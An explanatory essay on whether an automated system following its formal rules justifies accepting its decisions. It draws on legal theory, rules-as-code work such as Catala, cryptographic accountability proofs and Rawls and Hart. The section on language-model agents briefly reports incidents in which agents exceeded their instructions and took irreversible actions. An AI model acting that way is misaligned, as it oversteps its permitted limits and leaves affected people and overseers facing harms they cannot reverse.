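# Is following the rules enough to justify accepting an automated decision?

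## The claim and the terms it depends on

Governments and companies use software for many decisions about individual people. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the examples of agencies working out who is eligible for a benefit and employers turning away applicants who lack a minimum qualification. Sometimes an official reads the software's result and decides what to do with it. In an automated decision, the result settles the matter without a human reviewing and approving it.

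Someone who receives an automated decision may ask why it should stand. One answer is that the system followed its rules. This is often true, since software is good at following rules, but it is harder to settle whether that is enough. The sufficiency claim is the view that if an automated system's operations conform to a formal rule set, that alone justifies an institution in accepting its outputs.

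### A heating grant

In an invented example, a town council offers a heating grant to households whose income last month was under 1,200. A programmer writes the condition as a single comparison, `income_last_month < 1200`. A household that enters 1,150 gets the grant, but one that enters 1,200 or 1,900 does not. No official looks at the application before the decision letter goes out.

The rule set consists of the explicit instructions that the system has to execute, here a single comparison. It does not include the council's resolution setting up the grant or the statute that lets the council spend money on heating. Those are the policy and law that the comparison ought to express, and somebody had to translate them into it.

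A system has procedural validity if it does exactly what its rule set prescribes. The heating program has it if it returns "yes" for every number below 1,200 and "no" for every other number. Procedural validity doesn't depend on whether 1,200 is a decent threshold or whether last month is the right month to look at.

The council accepts the output by treating it as its own decision, which means paying or withholding the money, recording the result, and defending it if the household complains. Running the program does not commit the council to any of this. For example, it could run the same comparison on last year's figures to estimate what the scheme will cost, without accepting any of the results as decisions.

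### Who makes the claim

Perez (2025) states the claim most plainly in *Impersonal Normativity and the Eclipse of Agency*. The paper defines procedural validity as the precise alignment of operations with a formal rule set, and its abstract calls this "a sufficient basis for institutional acceptance". The reasoning draws on philosophy of language, legal theory and recent criticism of algorithmic governance. An official who refuses a grant can explain what she intended and how she read the rule. Perez argues that in an automated system, "reproducible form" replaces intention and interpretation. Anyone can enter 1,150 into the heating program again and get the same answer, and on this view that repeatability justifies accepting the answer.

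Perez then names three features of language that keep up an appearance of impartiality. The passive voice ("the application was refused") lets a writer leave out who refused it. Nominalisation turns an action into a noun, so "we refused you" becomes "refusal of the application". Deictic neutrality means avoiding words such as "I", "you" and "today", which tie a sentence to a speaker and a moment. Startari (2025) similarly argues that the passive voice in machine-generated text simulates objectivity and produces legitimacy through structure instead of content.

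These observations are in tension with the claim. According to Perez, the same three features conceal the absence of individual responsibility. If an institution accepts a decision partly because of wording that conceals this absence, the wording helps explain the acceptance but hardly justifies it. Perez also lists limits of procedural validity: responsibility gaps, where nobody answers for a harm; masked biases; and semantic drift, in which the meaning of a term shifts over time. As a remedy, Perez proposes research into restoring minimal forms of agency without losing efficiency. If procedural validity needs that remedy, it is either sufficient in a weaker sense than the word suggests or sufficient for something other than justification.

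Startari (2025), in *The Codex of Authority*, argues from legal theory that a rule in an automated environment is valid because it compiles, and no longer because a sovereign declares it valid. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can run. It rejects code that breaks the grammar of the programming language, but does not test whether the code is wise or lawful. More formally, Startari holds that a norm is valid for a given software release if and only if it meets two conditions. Its modules must compile deterministically, so that the same source in the same environment always yields the same program. Its "enforcement mapping", the link from the rule to its data, triggers and sanctions, must also pass the acceptance tests approved for that release. The council's comparison would therefore be valid once the code compiled and the connection to the payment system passed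 its tests. *Delegatio Ex Machina* (2025) similarly argues that the authority of institutions now rests on compiled rules rather than on decision-makers.

The details of Startari's paper are in tension with the slogan. A person or body with authority has to approve the acceptance tests, because a compiler can't, so the rule's validity still depends on that authority. Another of his axioms treats deployment without enactment as *ultra vires* (beyond legal power) and requires its rejection. Yet he later writes that a statute is valid because its compiled version passes the tests, not because a legislature enacted it. That is hard to reconcile with the axiom, which is the more cautious statement.

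Startari also acknowledges what can go wrong. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an organisation that ran on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out an agreement automatically. The flaw let the attacker redirect its funds, and there was no human in the process to interpret the rules differently. Startari argues that such systems fail by successfully executing flawed rules. Among other remedies, he proposes checking meaning as well as syntax, which suggests he does not think compilation is enough to justify a result.

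Both papers are self-published. Perez's is on Zenodo, an open repository where researchers deposit their own work. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's profile *Zenodo*, the repository performs no peer review and leaves users to judge the quality of its contents. Startari calls his paper an "autonomous preprint". A catalogue lists it under the journal title *AI Power and Discourse*, which is easy to confuse with *AI & Power Discourse Quarterly* (2025). The publisher of the *Quarterly* describes the seven articles in its July 2025 issue as peer-reviewed, but Startari's preprint dates from September.

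The claim has little scholarly authority behind it, but it deserves examination because an institution can rely on it without citing anybody. Startari (2025), in *Designing Accountability*, imagines an insurer that wrongly denies a patient coverage and replies that the decision followed formal rules, while the software vendor insists that the system worked as intended. He also imagines universities defending automated rankings of applicants in the same way. He names no insurer or university, so these examples don't show how often this happens. Startari describes a world where institutions rely on something like the sufficiency claim, but he does not recommend it. He wants a named human to make every irreversible decision that affects a person's rights, and to give reasons for it.

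### Sufficient for what?

The sufficiency claim is that, for every system and every output, if the system's operations conformed to its rule set, then the institution is justified in accepting the output. The converse is that the institution is justified only if the operations conformed, which would make conformity necessary. A person can hold either view without the other.

Suppose a faulty copy of the heating grant program compares incomes with 1,210 where the rule set prescribes 1,200. A household with 1,150 gets a "yes" from the faulty copy, just as it would from a sound one, and the council may well be justified in paying. This is evidence that conformity to the rules isn't necessary for justification, but it has no bearing on whether conformity is sufficient. Refuting sufficiency requires a case in which a program did exactly what its rule set prescribes and the institution was still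 wrong to accept the result. One such case is enough, because the claim is universal. Even then, conformity might still count in favour of a decision, or be one requirement among several.

The phrase "a sufficient basis for institutional acceptance" also has a descriptive and a normative reading. Read descriptively, it means that institutions do in fact accept outputs once they are satisfied that the system conformed. One would check this by watching institutions at work or by running experiments. Read normatively, it means that they are justified in doing so, and then the relevant support is legal and moral argument. (Theorists of legitimacy draw a parallel line between perceived legitimacy, people's belief that a power is rightly held, and normative legitimacy, the actual permissibility of holding it.)

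Startari explicitly takes the descriptive side, calling his account "not a normative endorsement". He adds that a stable grammar can simulate neutrality provided that the institution already accepts the software pipeline as the authoritative route to legal effect. He therefore assumes acceptance rather than deriving it from conformity. Perez is harder to place, because the talk of "impersonal justification" suggests the normative reading, while the list of limits suggests the descriptive one.

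The claim that following the rules is enough concerns whether people should accept an automated decision, so it cannot be established by showing that they do accept it. A council could accept every output of its heating program for ten years without a complaint and still have been wrong to do so since the first week.

### Written rules and learned patterns

The meaning of "conformity to a rule set" depends on the kind of system. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation. In the simplest, people work out rules through an ordinary policy process and programmers translate them into software, as with the heating grant. In the second, developers train a model to imitate informal human judgement. For example, software can learn to grade essays from the marks teachers gave to earlier ones. The third, which the chapter calls predictive optimization, finds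 patterns in data that predict some outcome and bases decisions on the predictions. For example, a lender might grant credit according to the repayment histories of similar borrowers.

Suppose the council dropped its comparison and trained a model on past records to predict which households will fall behind on their fuel bills. The model would also execute instructions exactly, combining the numbers set by training in the same way each time, and in that thin sense it would conform to a rule set. But nobody wrote those numbers down to express a policy. An engineer could confirm that the machine had done its arithmetic correctly, but that would not show whether the council had decided to act on the pattern the model had learned.

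A defender of learned systems could answer that these systems have better reasons behind them than most written rules, because a model uses a criterion only so far as it helps predict the chosen outcome. According to the chapter, predictive optimization does have something like this advantage if the outcome is a good stand-in for the decision-maker's goal. But the advantage then comes from the choice of outcome, not from conformity. The sufficiency claim is most plausible for programs that execute written rules, so if it fails for them, it will fail for learned systems too.

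The claim has some support when it concerns written rules. The chapter takes a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between two senses in which a decision can be arbitrary. It may be inconsistent, so that two people in the same position get different results because they applied on different days or met different officials. That is unfair to whoever does worse, and it stops people from planning their lives around what an institution will do. Software that applies one fixed scheme to everybody directly fixes this. A decision may also be arbitrary because there is no good reason for its basis, however consistently the institution applies it. If a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes, the choice is arbitrary in this sense, and following the shoe rule exactly does not change that.

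### The premises

Conformity means that a program followed its instructions. Showing that an institution was justified in settling a person's affairs that way takes further premises, six of which are the most important. A defender of the claim that conformity is sufficient could argue that each premise either holds whenever conformity does or does not matter. Conformity would then be enough by itself. If the institution must instead establish the premises separately, conformity is only one of several requirements, and the defender has moved to a weaker claim.

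1. Conformity can be shown, and the facts entered are true. Unless somebody can establish that the program did what its rule set prescribes, "it followed the rules" is only an assertion. The input matters as well. If a clerk types 1,510 for 1,150, a flawless comparison refuses a household that qualifies. A loan applicant can point out an error in her credit file to a loan officer, as the textbook chapter notes, but may have no equivalent opening in an automated process.

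2. Following a procedure justifies its result. Some procedures plausibly work like this: if the council drew lots fairly for a single spare grant, the winner would need no further title to it. The premise is that a decision about eligibility resembles the draw in this respect.

3. The rule set means what the law means. The council's resolution contains the words "household" and "income", and the program contains a number in a field. Whether a lodger belongs to the household, or a tax refund counts as income, is a question that somebody answered before the first application arrived. It may have been the programmer. The textbook chapter warns that programmers who face an imprecise policy may make such judgement calls themselves and so take over the authority to define it.

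4. No one's intention is needed. An official who signs a refusal has, at least in principle, made up her mind to refuse. Nobody at the council makes up their mind about the household with 1,900. Perez comes close to stating this premise outright in holding that reproducible form can replace intention and interpretation. The refusal has to count as the council's decision all the same.

5. The rules have a lawful origin. The program would run identically if the council had no legal power to set an income limit at all. In the Australian scheme known as Robodebt, software raised welfare debts by a method that the law did not permit. Startari's axiom against deployment without enactment amounts to an admission that this premise is indispensable.

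6. The rules leave nothing to judge in the individual case. Suppose a household's income last month came to 1,300 because an employer finally paid wages owed since the spring. If the law lets an official take that into account, a single comparison cannot be the whole of the decision. The sufficiency claim requires that no such power exists, or that no case will ever call for it. Startari builds the requirement into his definition of a compiled rule, which institutional systems must be able to apply "without discretionary mediation".

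## What conformity to a rule set is and how it is checked

Suppose a household enters an income of 1,150 and the heating grant program refuses it. When the household complains, the council replies that the program followed its rules. A court might presume that the computer was working properly until somebody produced evidence against it, but that presumption isn't evidence about the program. To back up its reply, the council needs a specification, a precise statement of what a program should do. The heating grant program should answer "yes" to every income below 1,200 and "no" to every other income. The council has to show that its program meets this specification and that this program, rather than an older copy or an official, produced the refusal.

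### Testing and proof

Most programmers check a program by testing it, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Testing incomes of 1,199, 1,200 and 1,900 would reveal the error if a programmer had typed "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", but it would miss a fault that affected only an income of exactly 700. Merigoux (2022), in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems*, recalls the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's warning that tests can reveal bugs but cannot rule them out.

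Testing quickly becomes harder as a program grows. According to Merigoux, the French income tax program takes several thousand variables as input, and a full set of tests would need a case for every combination of inputs that triggers a particular provision. A lawyer has to work out the right answer to each case by hand. The French administrations he observed still rely mainly on tests.

A mathematical proof covers every input at once. The law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016; final version 2017) describes several ways to produce one. Programmers can annotate a program with logical statements and prove each of them, or write it with tools that build the program and its proof together. If there are few enough inputs, a computer can try them all. Researchers have proved the core of an operating system correct, but proofs take a lot of work and are sometimes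 infeasible. Merigoux reports that researchers tried to connect the code of Parcoursup, France's admission system for higher education, to the published description of its algorithm, but technical difficulties stopped them from finishing.

### Procedural regularity

A proof about a program does not show whether the council used that program in the refused household's case. Kroll and colleagues give an example from American elections, where many jurisdictions require voting software to pass certification, yet officials have often run updated, uncertified versions instead.

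Publishing the source code would not settle the matter either, because the household could still wonder whether the published rule was the one used to decide the household's application. Publishing the inputs as well would expose every other applicant's income. Some institutions also have good reason to keep a rule secret. If a tax authority published how it chooses whom to audit, people could more easily avoid being chosen.

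Kroll and colleagues therefore look for a way to prove procedural regularity, which they define as decisions "made under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". This is close to procedural validity, but it also requires the institution to fix its rules beforehand and use the same ones for everybody. Their method has two main tools.

The first tool is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Before applications open, the council runs a calculation on its program file that produces a short string of characters and a separate opening key. It prints the string in a newspaper and keeps the key. Nobody can work out the program from the string. If a court later demands the program, the council hands it over with the key, and the court checks that they match the printed string. The council cannot swap in another program undetected, because finding one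 that also matched would take an infeasible amount of computing.

The council could still commit to nonsense or destroy the key. The court would then know that the council had misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. The court would also have to open the commitment to learn anything from it.

The other tool, a zero-knowledge proof, lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard classroom example, Anna holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. Ben, who is colour-blind, doubts that they differ. He takes the balls behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again, and Anna tells him whether he swapped. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben therefore has excellent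 reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

Cryptographers have turned this idea into calculations that work for any program. For each application, the council makes three commitments: A to the program, B to the household's data and C to the decision. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof that running the program in A on the data in B gives the decision in C. Anyone can check the proof without opening the three envelopes. If the council had sealed nonsense in A, it could not produce a valid proof. If the same A appears in every proof, every household got the same program. Kroll and colleagues concede that these methods can be inefficient for some applications, so an institution has to decide whether this much accountability is worth the inefficiency.

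They apply the method to the Diversity Visa Lottery, in which the US State Department awards 50,000 residence visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Software puts the applicants from each country in random order, and the Department takes winners from the top. For the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led the Department to announce incorrect results at first. Some applicants suspect that the lottery favours people who have helped the US government. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it.

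Kroll and colleagues would replace those numbers with a seed, a short random number from which a program computes all the others in a fixed way. The Department could make the seed by combining a number drawn at a public ceremony with one it had committed to earlier, so that it could not steer the result. The lottery would then always give the same result for the same seed and applications. The Department could publish its commitments and a proof that the sealed software and applications produce the announced winners.

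Under the proposal, the Department could add invented applicants to the list before sealing it and give their visas to anyone it liked. The proof would still be valid, because it covers the applications in the envelope, whether or not real people submitted them. The article acknowledges this gap in a footnote and points to research on secure voting for methods of detecting extra entries.

### Three relations

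The heating grant decision is right only if the program matches the specification, the specification matches the law, and the record matches the facts. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

The faulty copy of the program, which compares incomes with 1,210, does not conform to the specification. Tests near the threshold would probably reveal the fault, and an attempt to prove conformity certainly would. The council could also use commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that it ran the sound copy.

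Now suppose that the council's resolution means income after tax, while the specification refers to income before tax. A household earns 1,300 before tax and 1,150 after it. The program refuses the grant, as the specification requires, and every proof about the program is valid. The refusal is still wrong, because the specification misstates the resolution. As Kroll and colleagues point out, a proof that software matches its specification does not show that the specification is "sufficiently detailed, correct, lawful, or socially acceptable". In their visa design, an oversight body has to establish that the sealed code implements the statute.

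If the clerk types 1,510 for 1,150, the record no longer matches the household's actual income. The council's commitment B would then bind the council to 1,510, which has some use as evidence because the council could not later deny what it had on file. But the zero-knowledge proof would correctly show that the program refuses an income of 1,510, even though the household qualifies for the grant.

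The council could try to extend the proof by adding "income after tax" to the specification, defining tax, and proving that the program follows the definition. Somebody would still have to judge whether the new definition matches the resolution. A proof connects one formal object to another, and neither the resolution, which is in ordinary language, nor the household's actual income is a formal object.

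Other evidence can help with these two relations. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that problems with a decision often begin outside the software, for example in its purpose or in a designer's assumptions. They want institutions to keep records of the whole process, from commissioning a system to investigating its effects. They also describe "unwitting opacity", where the people responsible for a system do not think to record the relevant choices. The council could note who decided that income means income before tax, and where the figure of 1,510 came from. These notes would let an investigator find the mistake, though they would not prove whether the refusal was right.

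### Writing statutes as programs

The gap between specification and law has had large consequences. France tried three times to modernise the software that pays its soldiers, whose pay involves 174 bonuses and supplements. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a complete disconnect between the military statutes and the teams that wrote the code, and reports that one military spouse's payslip came to 3 cents. *CUTECat* (2024) adds that the payroll system, Louvois, made incorrect payments for several years, and that some households had to repay money long after they received it.

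Merigoux and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the work is usually divided. In French administrations, the legal department reads the statutes and writes a specification in ordinary language. Programmers turn that specification into code, often without looking at the statute. Programmers and lawyers interviewed at one administration said that the specification was often ambiguous and that programmers spent hours on the phone with lawyers to clarify it.

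Their remedy is Catala, a programming language for statutes that already describe a calculation, such as those on taxes and family benefits. Writing such law directly as executable code is known as rules as code. In a Catala file, each paragraph of the statute appears next to the code that expresses it. A lawyer and a programmer write the file together, and each can check the other's reading paragraph by paragraph.

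Catala also follows the way statutes are organised, with a general rule first and exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code lets people who sell their main home exclude up to 250,000 dollars of the gain from their income. A later paragraph raises the limit to 500,000 dollars for certain married couples. In an ordinary programming language, a programmer would have to rearrange this and test for the exception first. In Catala, the programmer keeps the statute's order and marks the later paragraph as an exception.

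A rule in the underlying logic has the form ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | j : c⟩, where c is the general result, j is the condition for it, and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. The program evaluates the exceptions first.

- If exactly one exception applies, its result is the answer.
- If no exception applies and j is true, the answer is c.
- If no exception applies and j is false, there is no answer.
- If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops with an error.

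Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to encode the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depends on 27 articles of the Social Security Code. The program is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. They compared its results with those of the official online simulator on a number of test cases and found no difference. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they also read its source code, which is part of the open-source project OpenFisca. They found that the code omitted a rule in article L755-12, under which the income cap does not apply to families with one child in the overseas territories. The project corrected the error after they reported it.

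In this case, reading the code closely against the statute revealed an error that comparing outputs did not. A proof that OpenFisca matched its design would not have revealed it either, because the design left out the exception.

Close reading is itself unreliable. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 French law students the Catala code for the opening of section 121, with one comparison sign deliberately reversed. After a short question-and-answer session, 7 students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly. Only 2 of those 7 had spotted the error. The researchers call this very encouraging, since none had programmed before and the whole session took two hours, but they admit that the study lacks scientific rigour. The result is less comforting for the claim that following the rules is enough, because the other 5 were willing to certify a program that contradicted the statute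 in front of them.

The team also tried to prove that the Catala compiler, which translates Catala into ordinary code, preserves the meaning of a program. They wrote about 3,500 lines of proof for a computer to check. While doing this, they found that one theorem they had planned to prove was false, and had to prove a different one. The proof covers the core of the language but not all its features. The working compiler does not use the proved code, so the researchers compared the two versions of the translation, about 100 lines each, side by side. Even checking a program against its specification therefore depends partly on people reading carefully.

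Later work has found further problems in specific parts of the law. One month after 31 January could be the last day of February or the first of March, and statutes often don't say which. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a Catala compiler feature that collects a program's date calculations and passes them to an analyser, which tries to show either that the choice of rounding can never change the result or that it can. Lawyers can then see where an ambiguity matters and decide how to resolve it. *Rules, Computation and Politics* reconstructs the French housing benefit calculation from the law and identifies small choices that programmers had made without anyone noticing.

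Programs in Catala can still contain bugs, even when lawyers and programmers write them together. To find these bugs, *CUTECat* applies concolic execution, which runs a program on real inputs, records which conditions decided its path, and then calculates new inputs that would send it down a different one. This can reach rare combinations of exceptions that no lawyer would think to test. If an answer looks normal, a person still has to judge whether it is legally correct.

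Checking a program also requires a source of correct answers. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, describe the French income tax program, which depends on a programming language and compiler that the tax administration designed in 1990. Their replacement compiler, Mlang, passes all 476 usable tests for 2018 that the administration's lawyers had written, according to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026). The same paper reports that researchers have checked encoded law by comparing it with an administration's own code, another calculator, or a single official outcome. Agreement between two programs doesn't prove that they are right, because both may contain the same misreading. The paper finds no earlier work that graded encoded rules against independent records of real outcomes as the law changed.

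### When no rule applies or two rules conflict

A system can have procedural validity only where its rule set prescribes something. The heating grant comparison gives an answer for every number, but a household might leave the income field blank. In some programming languages, a blank counts as zero in a comparison, so the household would get the grant. The specification doesn't cover blanks, so neither a "yes" nor a "no" would conform to it or violate it.

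Larger rule sets have more gaps of this kind, and designers handle them differently. In Catala, a yes-or-no condition counts as false unless some rule makes it true, so if no rule settles whether a household qualifies, the answer is no. In *A decision-support system applied to Law*, Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues (2026) instead describe a program that advises a human user, in this case police forces deciding whether European law allows them to share data. They chose this design because they hold that legal decisions in critical contexts cannot be fully automated.

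For each legal rule, their program checks whether the rule applies to the situation and, separately, whether the situation meets the rule's conditions. After running all the checks, it discards any result that an exception overrides and bases its output on the rest.

| What the program finds | What it returns |
|---|---|
| No rule applies | The situation is outside the scope of the regulations |
| Rules apply, but the situation meets the conditions of none | "Undecided", with a request for more information |
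| The situation satisfies an obligation and a permission | Obligation |
| The situation satisfies a permission and a prohibition | "Contradictory", with the conflicting rules |

If the user cannot supply the missing information, the case stays undecided. If two rules conflict, the program prompts the user to choose which should prevail. It adds the answer as a temporary rule and submits it to an expert for validation. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most conflicts to come from mistakes in the encoding, such as a missing exception, rather than from the law itself.

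Their main example shows how much a conformity check depends on rules that no statute states outright. Under article 10 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, police may process sensitive data, such as health records, "only where strictly necessary" and only on certain grounds. The researchers encoded this as a conditional permission. The word "only" also implies that processing is otherwise forbidden, so they added a general prohibition and a rule that gives the permission priority over it.

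If the rule set left out the prohibition, an officer whose request failed the conditions would get "undecided" instead of "prohibition". Both versions would execute their rules perfectly, so preferring the full version requires knowing what article 10 means.

Bouche-Pillon and colleagues can send a hard case to a person because their program only gives advice. If a heating grant is fully automated, its designers have to decide in advance whether a blank or a conflict leads to a grant, a refusal or a referral to an official, and a referred case is no longer decided automatically.

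### Learned models and language-model agents

The cryptographic tools also work for learned models. If the council trained a model to predict which households will fall behind on their fuel bills, it could commit to the model's numbers and prove that a given score came from them. According to Kroll and colleagues, it could also prove some simple properties, such as that a decision would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. Proving facts about how a model learned its numbers is harder. A Montreal AI Ethics Institute research summary describes early work on zero-knowledge proofs of training, which had not got beyond logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model.

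These proofs still need a specification, and learned models often lack one that sets out the steps to a decision. Merigoux distinguishes laws that prescribe a process from laws that only constrain the result. Tax law prescribes how to calculate the amount, while employers can choose staff as they like under hiring law, provided they don't discriminate against protected groups. A learned model can conform to a law that constrains results, and an auditor can check this without knowing how the model works.

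But such a check may reveal little about an individual case. French law requires universities to admit a minimum percentage of students with state scholarships. An auditor has to look at the whole log of decisions, because no single admission can meet or break that requirement. An applicant who asks why the university rejected her would learn only that the overall percentage met the minimum. Merigoux reports that in 2018 France's constitutional court ruled out statistical learning systems for administrative decisions because they lack accountability.

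Language-model agents raise a different problem. These are programs built around a language model that can take actions, such as looking up a file or sending a letter. The council could give an agent the text of its resolution and tell it to decide the applications. Although this written policy looks like a rule set, the computer does not execute it. The computer executes the language model's calculations, with the policy and the household's data as input.

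A zero-knowledge proof for the agent would therefore show that this model received this policy and this application and produced this refusal, but not that the refusal follows from the policy. In the original heating program, correct execution and correct application of the rule are the same thing, but the agent's model can run correctly and still misapply the rule. The council could then have a perfect record of the computation behind a refusal that contradicts its own resolution.

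In practice, the council would have to measure how often the agent follows the policy. Testers would write applications with known answers and run the agent on each one several times, since the same input can produce different outputs. Even a perfect score would not rule out errors. If the agent made no mistakes in 1,000 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A council that received 40,000 applications could then expect up to 120 wrong decisions. This calculation also assumes that the real applications resemble the test cases.

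*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) refers to published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions and took actions that nobody could reverse. These incidents show that agents sometimes break their instructions, but not how often. The paper also points out that current protocols can establish that an agent had permission to use a tool or a database, but not under what legal authority it acted. It proposes a public registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, with a check of each action against machine-readable legal terms. It lists empirical validation among its open questions.

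Another approach uses a language model only to translate the law into a program, once. People and software check the program before it decides any cases. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), a language model translates legal texts into an extension of Catala that can also express obligations and points in time. Because the translation may contain errors, a small checker that doesn't depend on the language model then tests it. For example, the checker uses a solver to search for any input that would make someone owe a negative amount of tax. If there is none, the program can't assign a negative tax to any taxpayer.

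Properties like this catch some mistakes and miss many others. A program that set everybody's tax at zero would pass the test for negative amounts. *Closing the Loop* also cites an experiment in which Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger used the language model GPT-4.1 to translate French tax law into Catala. The code was syntactically valid, meaning it followed Catala's grammar, in 88.8 per cent of cases. This figure does not measure how often the code calculated the right tax.

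*Law And Order* (2026) has a narrower target. It describes a system that turns tax forms and their instructions into programs, and uses example tax returns to find and repair errors. The first stage uses conventional pattern matching to extract the boxes on a form and their definitions. The researchers checked its output by hand on the main US federal form and on forms from eleven states, and observed no errors. This audit does not cover the calculations that the system writes afterwards. Because the system aims to reproduce the form and its instructions exactly, it would also reproduce any mistake the tax agency made in writing them.

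## When following a procedure justifies the result

Even if the council could prove that its program had followed its rules in every case, it would still need a reason to think that following them makes a refusal right. For some decisions there is a very good reason. If a school has 60 places left and 90 children with equally strong claims to them, it can put the names in a drum and draw 60. If the draw is fair, the school doesn't owe a disappointed parent any further explanation of why another child won. The claim that following the rules is enough to justify automated decisions depends on those decisions resembling this draw.

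### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1999) asks two questions to explain what is special about cases where following a procedure justifies the result: whether a standard for the right result exists apart from the procedure, and whether the procedure is sure to meet it.

In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to produce it. Suppose several people want to share a cake equally, so they have one person cut it and take the last piece. Equal shares are the right result whatever procedure they use. The cutter will be left with the smallest slice if the slices are uneven, so a cutter who wants as much cake as possible and can cut evenly will make them equal. Rawls thinks such procedures are rare, if not impossible, where much is at stake in practice.

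A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of trial rules guarantees this. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person. Rawls calls this a miscarriage of justice and notes that it can come from an unlucky combination of circumstances, even when no one is at fault.

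In pure procedural justice, there is no standard for judging the outcome independently of the procedure. Rawls gives the example of gambling, where the distribution of money after a series of fair bets is fair, or at least not unfair, whoever ends up with it. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, uses the example of a lottery in which every ticket has an equal chance. According to the entry, the outcomes of a pure procedure are just because the procedure is just, while other procedures are just because of their outcomes.

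For Rawls, a series of bets justifies the resulting distribution of money only under certain conditions. The bets must be voluntary, nobody may cheat or expect to gain on average, and people must start betting in fair circumstances. The bets must also actually take place, because almost any distribution could have resulted from some series of fair bets. If the mere possibility were enough, a thief could justify keeping what he stole.

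Rawls also points out that pure procedural justice has a practical advantage, because nobody has to keep track of the endless variety of people's circumstances. An institution with 40,000 applications to decide has an obvious motive to avoid that work.

### A lottery, a trial and a grant

In the school lottery, no list exists of the 60 children who ought to get in, so only a fair draw can justify the result. The head teacher couldn't skip the draw and write down 60 names, even if the draw might have produced those names. If software makes the draw, a proof that it ran as announced is therefore very valuable. The sealed seed that Kroll and colleagues proposed for the US visa lottery would help provide such a proof.

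Even in a lottery, following the rules is not quite enough. A program could perfectly follow rules that give the head teacher's nephew ten tickets and everybody else one. A procedure can make its result fair only if the procedure itself is fair. The list of entrants matters too, because a child whom the clerk left off it has a valid complaint even if the draw itself was fair.

Following the rules justifies less in a criminal trial. A defendant has good reason to object if the court broke its own rules, but he isn't guilty just because the court followed them. A computer that applied the rules of evidence perfectly would still convict some innocent people, because witnesses lie and coincidences happen.

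The heating grant would be like the cake if the program always received the household's true income, as the resolution defines income. Whether that income was under 1,200 is a fact that exists before the household applies, and a correct comparison always gives the right answer about the number it receives. Following the program would then guarantee the right result.

This guarantee depends on accurate data and a correct specification, just as equal slices depend on a steady hand. A typing error or a misreading of the resolution is enough to break it, so in practice the grant is a case of imperfect procedural justice, like the trial. Even if the guarantee held, the program would only detect an entitlement that the household already had because of its income and the resolution, whereas the school lottery creates an entitlement.

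### Final rulings and correct rulings

The council could try to abolish the independent standard by deciding that a household qualifies if and only if the program returns "yes". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart examined a similar idea, that the law is whatever the courts say it is, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

Hart compares a court to the scorer in a game. Without a scorer, players can apply the scoring rule themselves and mostly agree. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, the score is in a sense whatever he says it is, because the players' own counts no longer affect the result. But the scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he records a run in cricket when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but he has still made a mistake.

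Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", where the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer's decisions in this game can't be right or wrong. People might enjoy playing it, but it would be a different game from cricket.

The council's new resolution would turn the heating grant into scorer's discretion. Every output would be correct by definition, so a household with an income of 1,150 could no longer call its refusal a mistake. But the council would then be helping whichever households the program picked, and could no longer claim to be helping those with low incomes. It would have no obvious answer to anyone who asked why it had adopted the scheme.

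Hart's distinction partly supports the defender, because disputes have to end. Hart points out that a game can allow appeals against the scorer, but the appeals must stop with someone who can also be wrong. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on legal argument, applies this to a guilty verdict. The judge's declaration makes the defendant guilty for the purposes of the legal system until another court overturns the verdict. The judge also asserts that the facts and the law support the verdict, and this assertion can be false even while the verdict stands.

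An institution can therefore be justified in acting on a wrong result. A prison officer should not release every prisoner he believes to be innocent, and a council cashier should not pay out grants that the program has refused. They are justified by a separate rule that makes the result final, like the one that makes the scorer's rulings final in Hart's game, and not by the fact that the procedure was followed. The heating program's answers are final only if the council or the law has made them final, and either could have done the same for a tired clerk's decisions.

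Hart adds that a game can contain only so much error before the players are no longer playing it. A match with a few bad rulings is still cricket, but it stops being cricket if bad rulings become frequent or the scorer rejects the scoring rule. Software can reach this limit quickly. A clerk who is careless about tax will get some applications wrong, but a program that uses income before tax will wrongly refuse every household whose income is below 1,200 only after tax.

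### Consistency and the record of human deciders

Defenders of procedures can also point to advantages that don't depend on every result being right. The heating program is consistent and predictable, it has no access to applicants' accents or surnames, and friendship doesn't affect its decisions.

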